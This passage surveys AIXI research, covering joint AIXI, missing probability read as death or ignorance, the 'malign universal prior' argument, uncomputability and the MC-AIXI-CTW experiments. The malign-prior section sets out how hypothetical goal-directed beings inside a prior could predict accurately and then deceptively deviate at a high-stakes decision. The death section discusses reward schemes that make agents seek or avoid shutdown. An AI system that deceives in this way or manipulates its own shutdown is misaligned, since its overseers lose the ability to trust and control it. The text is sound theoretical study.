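According to Wyeth and Hutter, researchers usually assumed without proof that joint AIXI would fail, and this presumed failure motivated the study of reflective AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter's own test uses an almost trivial environment in which the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its only percept is a reward equal to its latest action.

If some program generated the actions, the whole string would have a computable source, and Solomonoff's theorem would guarantee that $M$ learns to predict it. But AIXI-like agents are not computable, so Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them. They adapt a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that for some uncomputable sequences of actions, $M$ never fully learns that the reward repeats the action. The probability it assigns to the true percept falls below some fixed number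 less than 1 infinitely often.

The combined probability that $M$ gives to all the true percepts so far therefore falls to 0. For example, if $M$ gives the true percept a probability of 0.9 at each of a hundred steps, the combined probability is at most about 0.00003. If the program for the repeating environment has 10 bits, AIXI's ordinary mixture gives the true percepts a combined probability of at least $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024, however many steps have passed and whatever the actions are. The joint mixture therefore lacks the dominance that AIXI's guarantees depend on.

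Normalising the mixture, the rescaling that Solomonoff used in his proof, solves much of this problem. Wyeth and Hutter show that if a deterministic environment in AIXI's class never stops, the normalised mixture's probability for the true percept approaches 1, whatever actions the agent takes.

Together, the two results show that joint AIXI has in effect learned that the reward repeats the action, but not that there will be another reward. Suppose that at some late step $M$ gives the true reward a probability of 0.9. Normalising brings this close to 1, so the wrong reward must have a tiny probability, perhaps 0.001. The remaining 0.099 goes to neither reward, because it belongs to programs that fit the history and then stop.

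This failure may never happen when joint AIXI chooses its own actions. The proof relies on actions chosen by an adversary, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence. In this environment it has an obvious reason to choose 1 whenever it expects the reward to match its action, and "always 1" is a very short program. Whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments is an open question. The positive result covers only deterministic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance. Unlike Solomonoff's theorem, it also does not bound the total error.

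In an aside, they mention another mixture that might be better than either. It takes every hypothesis about the joint string, uses only the hypothesis's predictions of percepts given actions, and lowers the hypothesis's weight only when those predictions are bad. Up to a constant factor, this mixture's probabilities are never lower than those of the joint mixture or AIXI's own. It would therefore learn the repeating environment whatever actions the agent takes, while still including universes in which one program produces both the actions and the percepts.

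### Missing probability as death

Ordinary AIXI also has missing probability. Bensinger's Xia proposed adding programs that halt, but Wyeth points out in his comments on the dialogue that standard AIXI already considers histories that end. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the shortfall is the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. For an environment ν, the probability of death after history $h$ and action $a$ is

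$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid ha)$$

An agent's life counts as over when it stops receiving percepts, because its policy chooses each action from a history that ends in a percept, and without a new one it has nothing to act on.

Martin and colleagues prove that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. They take an environment with missing probability and add a percept with a reward of 0. This percept receives exactly the missing probability and repeats forever once it appears. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because a reward of 0 and the absence of a percept both add nothing to the total. So an agent with missing probability acts as if death had a reward of 0, even though no one specified that reward.

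Because death has an implicit value of 0, whether the agent avoids it depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative. Suppose one action brings a reward of 0.6 at every step and another ends the agent's life. The agent stays alive, since 0.6 per step is better than 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive brings −0.4 per step while dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die. Subtracting the same number from every reward normally changes no decision, and it would change none here if the designer had included an explicit death percept with reward 0 and lowered that reward to −1 too.

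The theorems are general for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately whenever one is available.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest a use for this. Designers who fear an AI system that keeps improving itself could give it only negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They would not have to specify and enforce a separate condition for shutting it down. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that wants to die is itself dangerous and that giving it a safe way to do so is a hard design problem. The suggestion also requires the agent to expect its percepts to end when it is destroyed. If it instead predicted them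 with a program that goes on reading rewards from the wreckage, it would not expect dropping an anvil on itself to end the negative rewards.

### Why survivors think they are safe

AIXI's estimate of its risk of death changes with experience. Suppose every step carries a one-in-six chance of death, whatever the agent does. AIXI's class also contains a safe twin of this environment, which produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never stops. The true environment gives each new percept 5/6 of the probability that the twin gives it, so each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the true environment against the twin by 5/6.

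If the twin's program is 10 bits longer, the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the true environment. After 38 steps they are about even, and after 76 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the twin. The agent has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving 38 steps. Only its death could count against the twin, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect. The agent takes its survival as evidence of safety, and the evidence seems stronger when it has survived greater danger.

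They also prove that along the agent's actual path, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death approaches zero, even in a risky environment. An agent has a positive chance of living forever only if the risks it faces add up to a finite total, so for such an agent the true risk approaches zero as well. An agent that faces a constant risk of one in six has no chance of living forever. The error occurs in finite lives, such as that of an agent that has survived 76 rounds and expects to be safe in the next.

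The result applies only to actions that the agent takes. In an example from the same paper, one action is always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, is always fatal. AIXI never jumps, so it never survives a risk, and its history gives it no reason to favour a program in which the jump is harmless. Its estimate of the danger can therefore stay where its prior set it. This partly answers Bensinger's worry about uninterrupted experience. AIXI does learn from a long series of percepts to expect another one, but only after the kinds of action it has been taking.

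### Missing probability as ignorance

The death reading treats a program that stops producing percepts as an environment in which the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, are not aware of any strong argument that missing probability tends to match an agent's chance of dying. Programs that stop are in the mixture because no procedure can filter them out, a limit of computation that is unrelated to physical dangers to the agent. On their alternative reading, a program that stops has failed as a predictor, but the percepts continue, and the missing probability represents complete ignorance about what they will be.

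To make this precise, they replace the single mixture with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that the agent regards as possible. The set contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the mixture does, so its members differ in how they divide the missing probability among the possible continuations of the history.

For example, an action might bring a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and a reward of 0.2 with probability 0.3, which leaves a probability of 0.2 missing. If the missing 0.2 is the probability of death, the expected reward is $0.5\times1+0.3\times0.2=0.56$. If instead the agent doesn't know how the 0.2 is divided between the two rewards, the probability of the higher reward could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The expected reward is then between 0.60 and 0.76, and the agent needs a rule for choosing a number in this range.

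Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For rewards that are never negative, it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(\text{reward}\ge b)\,db$$

The integral builds the reward up from zero in layers and multiplies each layer by the probability that the reward reaches it. In the example, the reward is always at least 0.2, so the first layer contributes 0.2. The layer from 0.2 to 1 has a guaranteed probability of only 0.5, so it contributes $0.8\times0.5=0.4$. The total is 0.60, the lowest value in the range. For the semimeasures in question, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected value of any distribution in the credal set, so an agent that maximises the integral assumes the worst about whatever it does not know.

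Subtracting 1 from both rewards, as in the earlier example, shows how the readings differ:

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Rewards 1 and 0.2 | Rewards 0 and −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.56 | −0.24 |
| Ignorance, with the Choquet integral | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Normalising | 0.70 | −0.30 |

The last two rows fall by exactly 1, so in those rows a change of scale cannot alter the agent's choices. The first row falls by only 0.8 because the value of death stays the same. The agent's switch from avoiding death to seeking it therefore depends on the death reading, and an agent that used the Choquet integral would not switch.

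The two readings agree if no reward is negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards, because the worst continuation is then an endless series of zero rewards, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral gives the usual value function in this case, so the standard definition of AIXI fits either reading.

If 0 is not a possible reward, the readings can lead to opposite choices. In one of their examples, action 1 always brings a reward of 1, while action 2 brings a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount starts at 1/2 and halves at each step. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1, while always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 if the missing probability means death. Under the Choquet integral, the missing probability goes to the worst continuation, which is an endless series of 1s. Action 2 then brings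 at least as much as action 1 in every case and is worth 4/3.

The agent that uses the Choquet integral makes a fatal mistake if the interaction really ends, while the agent that treats the end of the program's predictions as death gives up reward for no reason if the interaction continues. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards would lower the Choquet value of action 2 back to 2/3 and reverse the first agent's choice, even if no action ever led to a reward of 0.

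The death reading is more flexible in one respect. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from sums of rewards to any continuous utility function, which assigns a number to each whole history. If histories can end, the designer can also assign a number to each finite history, and so choose the value of death. But the resulting values may be harder to compute. Choquet values can be approximated from below whenever the mixture and the utility function can, but under the death reading this generally fails when rewards can be negative.

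Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and they suggest that a well-founded way of normalising might be better. Normalising also allowed joint AIXI to learn that the reward repeats its action. But a normalised mixture always predicts another percept, even after an anvil has destroyed the agent, so only programs that predict low rewards could lead an agent that used it to avoid the anvil.

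## Short programs that contain reasoning agents

No program in AIXI's class can contain AIXI, but some may contain other agents. A program that simulates a whole universe also simulates any life that evolves there. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, argued that such beings could take control of the universal prior's most important predictions, and he called the prior "malign" for this reason. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, set out the argument at greater length. It has five premises:

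1. The universal prior counts a program's length but not its running time, so short programs that simulate whole universes have considerable weight.
2. In some of these universes, beings evolve that can reason and have goals.
3. These beings realise that someone elsewhere may be making decisions with a universal prior, and that programs that simulate their universe and read bits out of it contribute to the predictions.
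4. They work out which data the user is predicting and reproduce them where such a program would read them. That program is shorter than any that produces the data directly.
5. They predict accurately until a decision they care about depends on the next prediction, and then make whichever prediction serves their goals.

The beings influence the mixture's predictions because those predictions depend on what each program would output, and the output of the beings' program depends on what they do. No signal has to pass between the universes, and nobody has to run the program.

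Only the first premise follows from the definition of the prior. The next three are conjectures. The fifth is a conjecture about motives, although the theorems on prediction error allow the behaviour it describes.

### 500 bits against 480

Suppose the user is predicting the bits that a camera records. The direct program simulates the user's universe from its beginning and outputs those bits. Xu thinks this program may be shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, because the universe began in a simpler state than the Earth did. But the program also has to locate the camera in the universe and specify how to read its bits. For illustration, if the physical laws and starting state take 200 bits and locating and reading the camera takes 300, the program is 500 bits long.

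The rival program uses 70 bits to simulate another universe and another 30 to read its output from one channel there, such as a particular spot at regular intervals. The inhabitants choose at random which data stream to imitate. If they chose among all streams in proportion to their prior weights, they would pick the camera's with probability $2^{-500}$, and the rival would need 600 bits in total. But they can ignore every stream that no important decision depends on. If the remaining streams have only $2^{-120}$ of the total weight, the chance of picking the camera's rises to $2^{-380}$, and the rival needs $100+380=480$ bits.

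Both programs fit the data so far, so the data do not change the odds between them. The rival has $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the weight of the direct program. In general, the rival outweighs the direct program if the inhabitants save more bits by concentrating on important streams than it takes to describe their universe and the output channel.

Xu estimates how much information it takes to specify the universe, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Programmers who compete to write short code have written the rule in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language, and Xu puts the information in the shortest version at about 4 bytes. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern within an 8-by-8 square and 2 bytes for the output channel, then rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The full range of his estimate is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

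The pattern is the weak point in this estimate. Xu cites a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game, but neither is close to intelligent life. Nobody knows whether any of the $2^{64}$ patterns in such a square leads to it.

Xu suggests that the inhabitants would concentrate on users whose universal machine gives the inhabitants' own universe a short program. He guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion has such users, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring all other universes and decisions saves 30 to 40 bits, far fewer than 128, so on these figures alone the direct program would win.

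The inhabitants also don't need the bits that a direct program uses to single out a decision-maker. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains that under the universal prior, the data could come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. A direct program therefore needs bits to place the sensor on a robot or a brain. The inhabitants care only about decision-makers, so they never consider the dust clouds. Wyeth reduces the dispute to whether describing the rival universe takes more bits than singling out a decision-maker, and he finds the answer unclear.

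Xu guesses that the saving is enormous, because it would take at least a megabyte of observations to establish that someone is making an important decision with a particular universal prior. But a short program can generate a megabyte of data, so the amount of data does not determine how long the direct program has to be.

### A belief or an attack

Wyeth at first rejected the argument because he thought the universal prior weighs evidence correctly. If the evidence favours the hypothesis that we live in a simulation, we should believe it too, and the predictor is not under attack. He changed his mind because the prior does not account for any predictor being part of a universe. People assume that whoever is reasoning about the world has a body somewhere in it. The universal prior lacks this assumption, so it gives a low probability to its data coming from a decision-maker, and a program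 full of beings who care about decision-makers can explain that in few extra bits.

Wyeth compares this reasoning to that of someone who thinks he was so unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock that a creator must have taken a personal interest in him. Wyeth now thinks the prior gives such reasoning more weight than we might. He still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", because so many other conditions would have to hold for it to be malign.

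### Finding the user

One condition is that the inhabitants can control a channel that a short program reads. They may be unable to control the simplest channels. In the Game of Life, for example, a short program might read one cell from the first step onwards, but it would output a long string of useless bits before life appeared. Xu reports Christiano's answer that the direct program has the same difficulty, because it has to wait until the camera exists. Some very large numbers have short descriptions, so a late start need not add many bits to a program. Wyeth still lists late starting times among the obstacles, because the program has to specify a time when the inhabitants are already sending.

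The inhabitants also can't see what the program outputs, so they have to guess how it reads their signal, though they can send the same message through many channels at once. If a program reads their 1s as 0s, its output fails to match the user's data and it drops out of the mixture, so the wrong guess doesn't lead to a wrong prediction. If half the possible programs read the signal correctly, the guess halves the rival's weight, which is a penalty of one bit.

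*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), by the blogger nostalgebraist, raises a more basic difficulty. The inhabitants live in a computable universe, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They can simulate people who use a computable approximation, but then they have to show that influencing the exact prior also influences the approximation.

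Simulation also takes time, which limits the inhabitants even though the universal prior does not penalize running time. Suppose they simulate a user whose approximation runs many programs, including the one that contains the inhabitants. Their simulation then contains a slower copy of themselves, along with irrelevant galaxies and programs. The inhabitants may therefore have to send a bit long before the simulated user reads the corresponding bit from the copy, and so before they know what to send.

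A commenter replies that the agents don't need a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how it will decide whom to trust without simulating it. Chess programs can play well even if they treat the moves deep in their search as random. The blogger accepts that inference might replace some of the simulation, but points out that in some problems even a tiny approximation error changes the result completely. Nobody has shown whether this is one of those problems.

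Reflective oracles would let the inhabitants refer to a prior that refers back to them, but this may not help. If the inhabitants act against what the oracle predicts, it can only give random answers, as in matching pennies. If they cooperate with it, several outcomes may be consistent, and nothing determines which one the oracle picks. The commenters did not agree on how much the inhabitants could communicate this way and had no formal model to settle the question.

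Even inhabitants who could do all this might not want to. Wyeth suspects that it may be a philosophical mistake to care about influencing universes one has no contact with. Xu considers whether the computing power would be worth more to them at home, and answers that they would spend it only once and might gain influence in many universes. If only one such civilisation in a thousand tried, specifying the rival would take 10 more bits, which would cut its advantage in the example from a million to about a thousand.

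Civilisations with opposite goals might also cancel each other out. Xu replies that a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that the simplest civilisation may dominate, and that equal rivals could agree to a lottery that gives each a 1 percent chance of controlling the outcome.

### Twenty bits to spend

Xu argues that a program can predict accurately and then deviate without extra instructions that would make it longer than a program that stays accurate, because the change follows from the goals of the program's inhabitants. A program for our universe would likewise not need a separate instruction for each thing people do.

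Solomonoff's theorem limits how often such deviations can succeed. In the example, the direct program is true and 500 bits long, so the theorem limits the summed squared error to 173, and an error of nearly 1 in a single prediction uses up about 1 of that. The rival program then permanently drops to zero weight, but the user may already have acted on its prediction.

If the mixture contains only these two programs, the extra log loss from not knowing which is true is at most about 20 bits, the size of the rival's head start. The inhabitants can use all 20 bits on one decision, in which case the mixture gives the true outcome a probability of one in a million. They can also let half of the rival's remaining weight deviate each time, which misleads the mixture about twenty times, but each time it still gives the true outcome a probability of one half. They do best to wait for the decision that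 matters most to them, and the theorem doesn't limit how long they can wait.

Wei Dai, a developer and writer whom Wyeth quotes, suggests that a civilisation could keep deviating by running a trillion simulations of the user's world, intervening in some of them, and then restarting those from a point that matches the user's real history. Wyeth replies that a program for such a simulation must also specify the moment of intervention. Only a few moments have short descriptions, so the interventions must become rare, and the predictor eventually learns not to expect them. But the complexity of a moment grows very slowly with time, so he thinks the threat could still influence decisions for many years.

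In the comments on Wyeth's essay, one participant relied on the error bounds to rule out a hypothesis with goals of its own. Another replied that such a hypothesis could wait indefinitely before making a false prediction, and said he might pay $400 for a post explaining how the bounds prevent this. He added that the hypothesis could make false predictions about actions the agent is unlikely to take.

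This second possibility is worse for AIXI than for a sequence predictor. The inhabitants could predict a reward of 0 forever after every action except the one they want. This threat would work like the dogmatic prior, but without anyone tampering with the universal machine.

### Charging for running time

The first premise fails if the prior penalises slow programs. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed such a prior, the speed prior, for a different reason. He objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which does not fit the usual idea of simplicity. In the form that Xu describes, a program's cost is its length plus the logarithm of its running time:

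$$\text{cost}=\ell(q)+\log_2(\text{running time of }q)$$

Doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. The rival is 20 bits shorter than the direct program, so it loses its lead if it runs more than about a million times as long. This seems likely if its inhabitants first have to evolve, discover their own physics and then simulate other universes. If it runs a billion times as long, the direct program has about a thousand times its weight.

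But the direct program is slow too, since it simulates a whole universe to predict one camera. If it takes $2^{400}$ steps, its length plus the base-2 log of its running time might come to 900 bits. For a shortcut that takes 700 bits to write and $2^{50}$ steps to run, the total is only 750, so the shortcut has far more weight than the direct program, which is the true description of the world. A strict time limit would exclude the true description from the mixture. The error bound would then hold only relative to programs that run within the limit, and a commenter on Wyeth's essay objects that nothing guarantees the best of these is free of goals.

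Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, that even very fast programs could be malign. The fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for a program and run it. Requiring that program to be fast can add more time to the search than it saves when the program runs. The shortest total time may therefore come from settling for a slower program with computation to spare, which it could use for goals of its own. Xu also suggests choosing the universal machine using very precise historical data, so that other civilisations would find it hard to predict the user's prior. That works only if they can't easily reconstruct the history and don't coordinate to influence many priors at once.

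Vanessa Kosoy doubts that a penalty on running time addresses the cause of the problem. In a review of Xu's essay, she argues that the problem affects any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own percepts. Such a reasoner can estimate what kinds of civilisation are common and what they would want, and conclude that one of them is producing its percepts, without simulating another universe. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, likewise holds that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction. Kosoy admits that her argument is informal. If she is right, a robust defence probably requires hypotheses that describe the agent as part of the world, which AIXI's do not.

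## Programs that approximate AIXI and play games

AIXI is not computable, and Leike and Hutter worked out how far from computable it is. They argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses at the agent's next action eventually settle on the action the agent would take. They think an ideal that no program can approach is useless as a guide to practical research.

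To prove that AIXI is not computable, Leike and Hutter suppose that a program could compute its actions. A computable environment could then run that program and give a reward of 0 while the agent acts as AIXI would, and 1 forever after the first different action. This environment would be in AIXI's class with some weight $w$. If it were the true environment, AIXI would get 0 at every step and, by on-policy convergence, come to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But the environment would have predicted every percept correctly, so its posterior would never fall below $w$, and a different action would always be worth at least $w$. AIXI would eventually have to take an action that AIXI does not take, which is a contradiction.

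Halting oracles give a scale for how uncomputable something is. A first-level oracle determines whether any given program will stop, a second-level oracle does the same for programs that can use the first, and so on. A program with a first-level oracle can compute exactly what is limit-computable. The table shows which level is enough for each agent.

| Agent | To find an optimal action | To stay within ε of the optimal value |
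|---|---|---|
| AIμ, in a known environment that never stops | First level | No oracle |
| AIXI, counting every reward it receives | Second level | First level |
| AIXI, as Hutter first defined it for an unlimited lifetime | Third level | Second level |

The two columns differ because of ties, since no estimate can confirm that two actions have exactly the same value. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best does not need to detect ties. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink towards zero as the agent ages, so the agent loses little by accepting near-best actions, as in the second column.

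The first two rows show that the agent is harder to approximate when the environment is unknown. An ordinary program can come within ε of AIμ, but replacing μ with the mixture ξ raises the requirement by one level. Hutter's original definition of value raises it by another level, because it counts only the rewards in histories that never end.

### Limits on length and time

Hutter's first computable version was AIXItl, which considers only policies whose programs have at most $l$ bits and run for at most $t$ computation steps per action. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length for proofs that a program never overestimates this reward. Then, before each action, it runs every program with such a proof and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

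By AIXI's measure of expected reward, AIXItl does at least as well as any policy that fits within the limits and has a short enough proof. It ignores better policies that lack such a proof, which is why the Gödel prior could leave it with nothing to act on. It is also too slow to be practical, since each action takes about $t\times2^l$ steps. If programs were limited to 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word in plain text, and each ran for a billionth of a second, one action could take 40 trillion years.

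### Averaging over suffix trees

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues built an agent that runs on an ordinary computer. They replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture over a much smaller class, and the exact search for the best action with random sampling. The agent is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, after Monte Carlo sampling and context-tree weighting, an algorithm for predicting bits that Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995.

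The models in the smaller class are suffix trees. A suffix tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones, and the number of bits it uses depends on their values. For example, it might use only the last bit when that bit is 1, but the last two bits when the last bit is 0. Each leaf of the tree stands for one such context and has its own probability for the next bit.

A binary code describes the shape of each tree. It has a 1 for every context that the tree splits further and a 0 for every context where it stops, except at the maximum depth, where the tree has to stop and so needs no bit. A tree with a code of $\Gamma$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-\Gamma}$, so small trees start with more weight than large ones, just as short programs start with more weight than long ones in AIXI.

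The probability at each leaf comes from a rule much like Laplace's. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in a context, the probability of another 1 is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$. Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability $P_{\mathrm{KT}}(n)$ of all the bits that have followed context $n$. (KT stands for Krichevsky and Trofimov, who proposed the rule.) Context-tree weighting then combines the trees with

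$$P_w(n)=\tfrac12\,P_{\mathrm{KT}}(n)+\tfrac12\,P_w(0n)\,P_w(1n)$$

where $0n$ and $1n$ are the two contexts that extend $n$ one bit further into the past. The first term covers the trees that stop at $n$, and the second covers those that split it. At the maximum depth only $P_{\mathrm{KT}}(n)$ remains.

With a maximum depth of 1, there are two trees. One predicts each bit without using the past, and the other uses the previous bit. Suppose the sequence starts with a 0, which serves only as context, and continues 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.

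| Context | Bits that followed it | $P_{\mathrm{KT}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5/1024 |
| Last bit 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 5/16 |
| Last bit 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 5/16 |

The tree that looks at the last bit gives the whole sequence a probability of $\frac{5}{16}\times\frac{5}{16}=\frac{100}{1024}$, which is 20 times the other tree's. The mixture's probability is the average of the two, $\frac{105}{2048}$. The tree that looks at the last bit now has a posterior of 20/21 and predicts a 1 with probability 7/8, while the other tree still predicts it with probability 1/2. The mixture's prediction is therefore

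$$\tfrac{20}{21}\times\tfrac78+\tfrac1{21}\times\tfrac12=\tfrac67$$

Greater depths use the same formula at every node. The number of trees rises from 2 at depth 1 to 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 at depths 2 to 5. But each new bit changes the counts only along one path, from the root to the context that matches the recent past. At depth 5, updating the six nodes on that path gives the exact average over all 458,330 models. At depth 96, the path has 97 nodes. The computation per bit therefore grows only in proportion to the depth.

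The agent turns this predictor into a model of an environment by writing its actions, observations and rewards as bits. The trees use the action bits as context but never predict them, just as ξ takes the actions as given. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues called the agent the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. That version used a single set of trees for all the bits of a percept. The fuller account gives each bit position its own set, so the third bit of the reward, for example, has separate statistics from the first bit of the observation. This version performed as well as the earlier one or slightly better.

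### Sampling imagined futures

Exact planning would still be impossible with this model. In the largest test, a version of Pac-Man, an action and a percept together take 26 bits, so planning only four steps ahead would mean considering up to $2^{104}$ (about $2\times10^{31}$) futures.

The agent samples futures instead. In each simulation it picks an action, draws a percept from the mixture, picks another action, and continues to the end of its planning horizon. It then adds the total reward to a running average for every action it took on the way. Most of its effort should go to promising actions, but an action that did badly once may just have been unlucky. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $m$ steps left, the agent therefore chooses the action $a$ with the largest

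$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward so far, $T$ is the number of times the search has visited a history, and $C$ is a constant. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried. As the number of simulations grows, the averages approach the values that expectimax would give for the same model.

The agent also updates its trees on each imagined percept and restores them afterwards. It therefore explores as AIXI does, because its plan takes account of what it would learn. But it can only value information it could use before the horizon. In the earlier Left and Right example, trying Right was worthwhile only with more than three steps left, so an agent with a horizon of two would never try it. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent sometimes act at random during training, with a probability that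 fell as it gained experience.

### From a four-cell maze to Pac-Man

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems. It was not given the rules and received only bits as input. The simplest problem was a corridor of four cells where every observation was the same. The others included a maze containing cheese, repeated noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and the games in the table, which also gives the training settings.

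| Problem | Bits per step | Steps of history the trees can see | Planning horizon | Steps for random actions to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 11 | About 9 | 5 | 7,000 |
| 4×4 grid | 4 | 24 | 12 | 7,000 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 6 | About 5 | 4 | 70,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 8 | About 5 | 2 | 7,000 |
| Partially observable Pac-Man | 26 | Fewer than 4 | 4 | 70,000 |

In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other gains 10. Listening loses 1 point and correctly reports the tiger's door 85 percent of the time. Opening the door not named in the report yields an average of −6.5 points after one report and about +6.7 after two matching reports. A good player must therefore combine several noisy observations, and a suffix tree can do this by keeping separate counts for each recent combination of reports.

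The opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best response is to play scissors until it loses to rock, then play paper once. Scissors breaks even on average against random play, and every loss to rock guarantees a win in the next round, so this policy earns 1/4 per round. An agent that looked only at its next reward would have no reason to choose scissors.

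Kuhn poker uses three cards, a King, a Queen and a Jack. The agent moved second against an opponent that played an equilibrium strategy, so it could average at most 1/18 of a chip per round.

To measure progress, Veness and colleagues stopped the random actions at various points and averaged the rewards over the next 5,000 steps. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ. Active-LZ learned much more slowly. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its tests for new distinctions were so slow that it completed only 50,000 steps in two days of computing. MC-AIXI-CTW can run for millions of steps because the time needed to update its trees does not grow as it runs. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI*, it can reach optimal play in rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid if it has enough computing time.

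Pac-Man was much harder. The agent moved through a 17×17 maze and could tell only whether there were walls next to it, whether a ghost or food was in its line of sight, whether it could smell food nearby, and whether a power pill was active. It gained 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and lost 50 if it was caught. Nobody knows the best possible score. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill.

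Its trees covered fewer than four steps of history, so they could not record which corridors the agent had already cleared. A game of Pac-Man lasts much longer than that. Deeper trees would help only partly, because a suffix tree learns about each context separately.

Aslanides made the opposite trade-off in AIXIjs, the browser-based program behind the maze experiments described earlier. In some demonstrations, the agent starts with a finite list of possible mazes that differ only in where the reward is. It can update the weights on the list exactly and does not forget old observations, but it cannot learn anything that is not on the list.

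### What the smaller mixture leaves out

The formula for the best action under Veness and colleagues' mixture looks almost the same as AIXI's. Both agents average over models, giving simpler ones more weight, and learn by Bayes' rule. But Veness and colleagues' agent uses a different class of models, so it lacks the universality that set AIXI apart from other Bayesian agents.

A very short program can print the sequence that has a 1 at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0s everywhere else. But a suffix tree of any depth never learns to predict the next 1. Each run of 0s is longer than any before it, so the context just before each 1 is new, and similar contexts were nearly always followed by another 0.

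Other rules can be written as suffix trees, but only as very large ones. One example is the rule that each bit is 1 exactly when an odd number of the previous 20 bits were 1s. All 20 bits matter, so the tree needs more than a million leaves. If the maximum depth is 96, the tree's code is about 2.1 million bits long, and the program has to learn the prediction at each leaf from separate data. The prior still favors simplicity, but simplicity is now measured in a language that has no counters or loops.

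The guarantees are narrower as a result. Veness and colleagues show that the agent's predictions converge in environments where the next percept depends in a fixed way on a limited number of recent steps, as long as the trees are deep enough. They also argue that the agent's average reward in such an environment approaches the best possible if it can always recover from mistakes, though they admit the argument is not completely rigorous.

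Even within that class, the total error keeps growing slowly, whereas Solomonoff's theorem gives a fixed limit. The predictor has to learn a probability at each leaf, which adds about half a bit of log loss every time the amount of data at that leaf doubles. For a tree with two leaves that each predict 500,000 bits, the added loss is about 21 bits, plus the length of the code for the tree.

Solomonoff's mixture avoids this growing cost if the true probabilities have a short program, but not if no program can compute them, as in the earlier example of the coin. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove an upper limit on the cost for a broad range of statistical models with adjustable parameters. If $n$ observations come independently from one source, then under standard conditions the mixture $M$ satisfies

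$$-\ln M(X^n)\le nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+O(1)$$

The first term is the log loss of the best setting of the parameters, $w_0$. The learning coefficient λ measures how many parameters the model effectively has, and $m$ is a related whole number that is often 1. In ordinary models, λ is half the number of parameters. It can be smaller if different settings give the same predictions. In one model that Troiani and Murfet use, the probability of a 1 is $(4+w_1+w_2)/16$. This depends only on the sum of the two parameters, so λ is typically 1/2 instead of 1, and a million observations add about 10 bits to the limit instead of 20.

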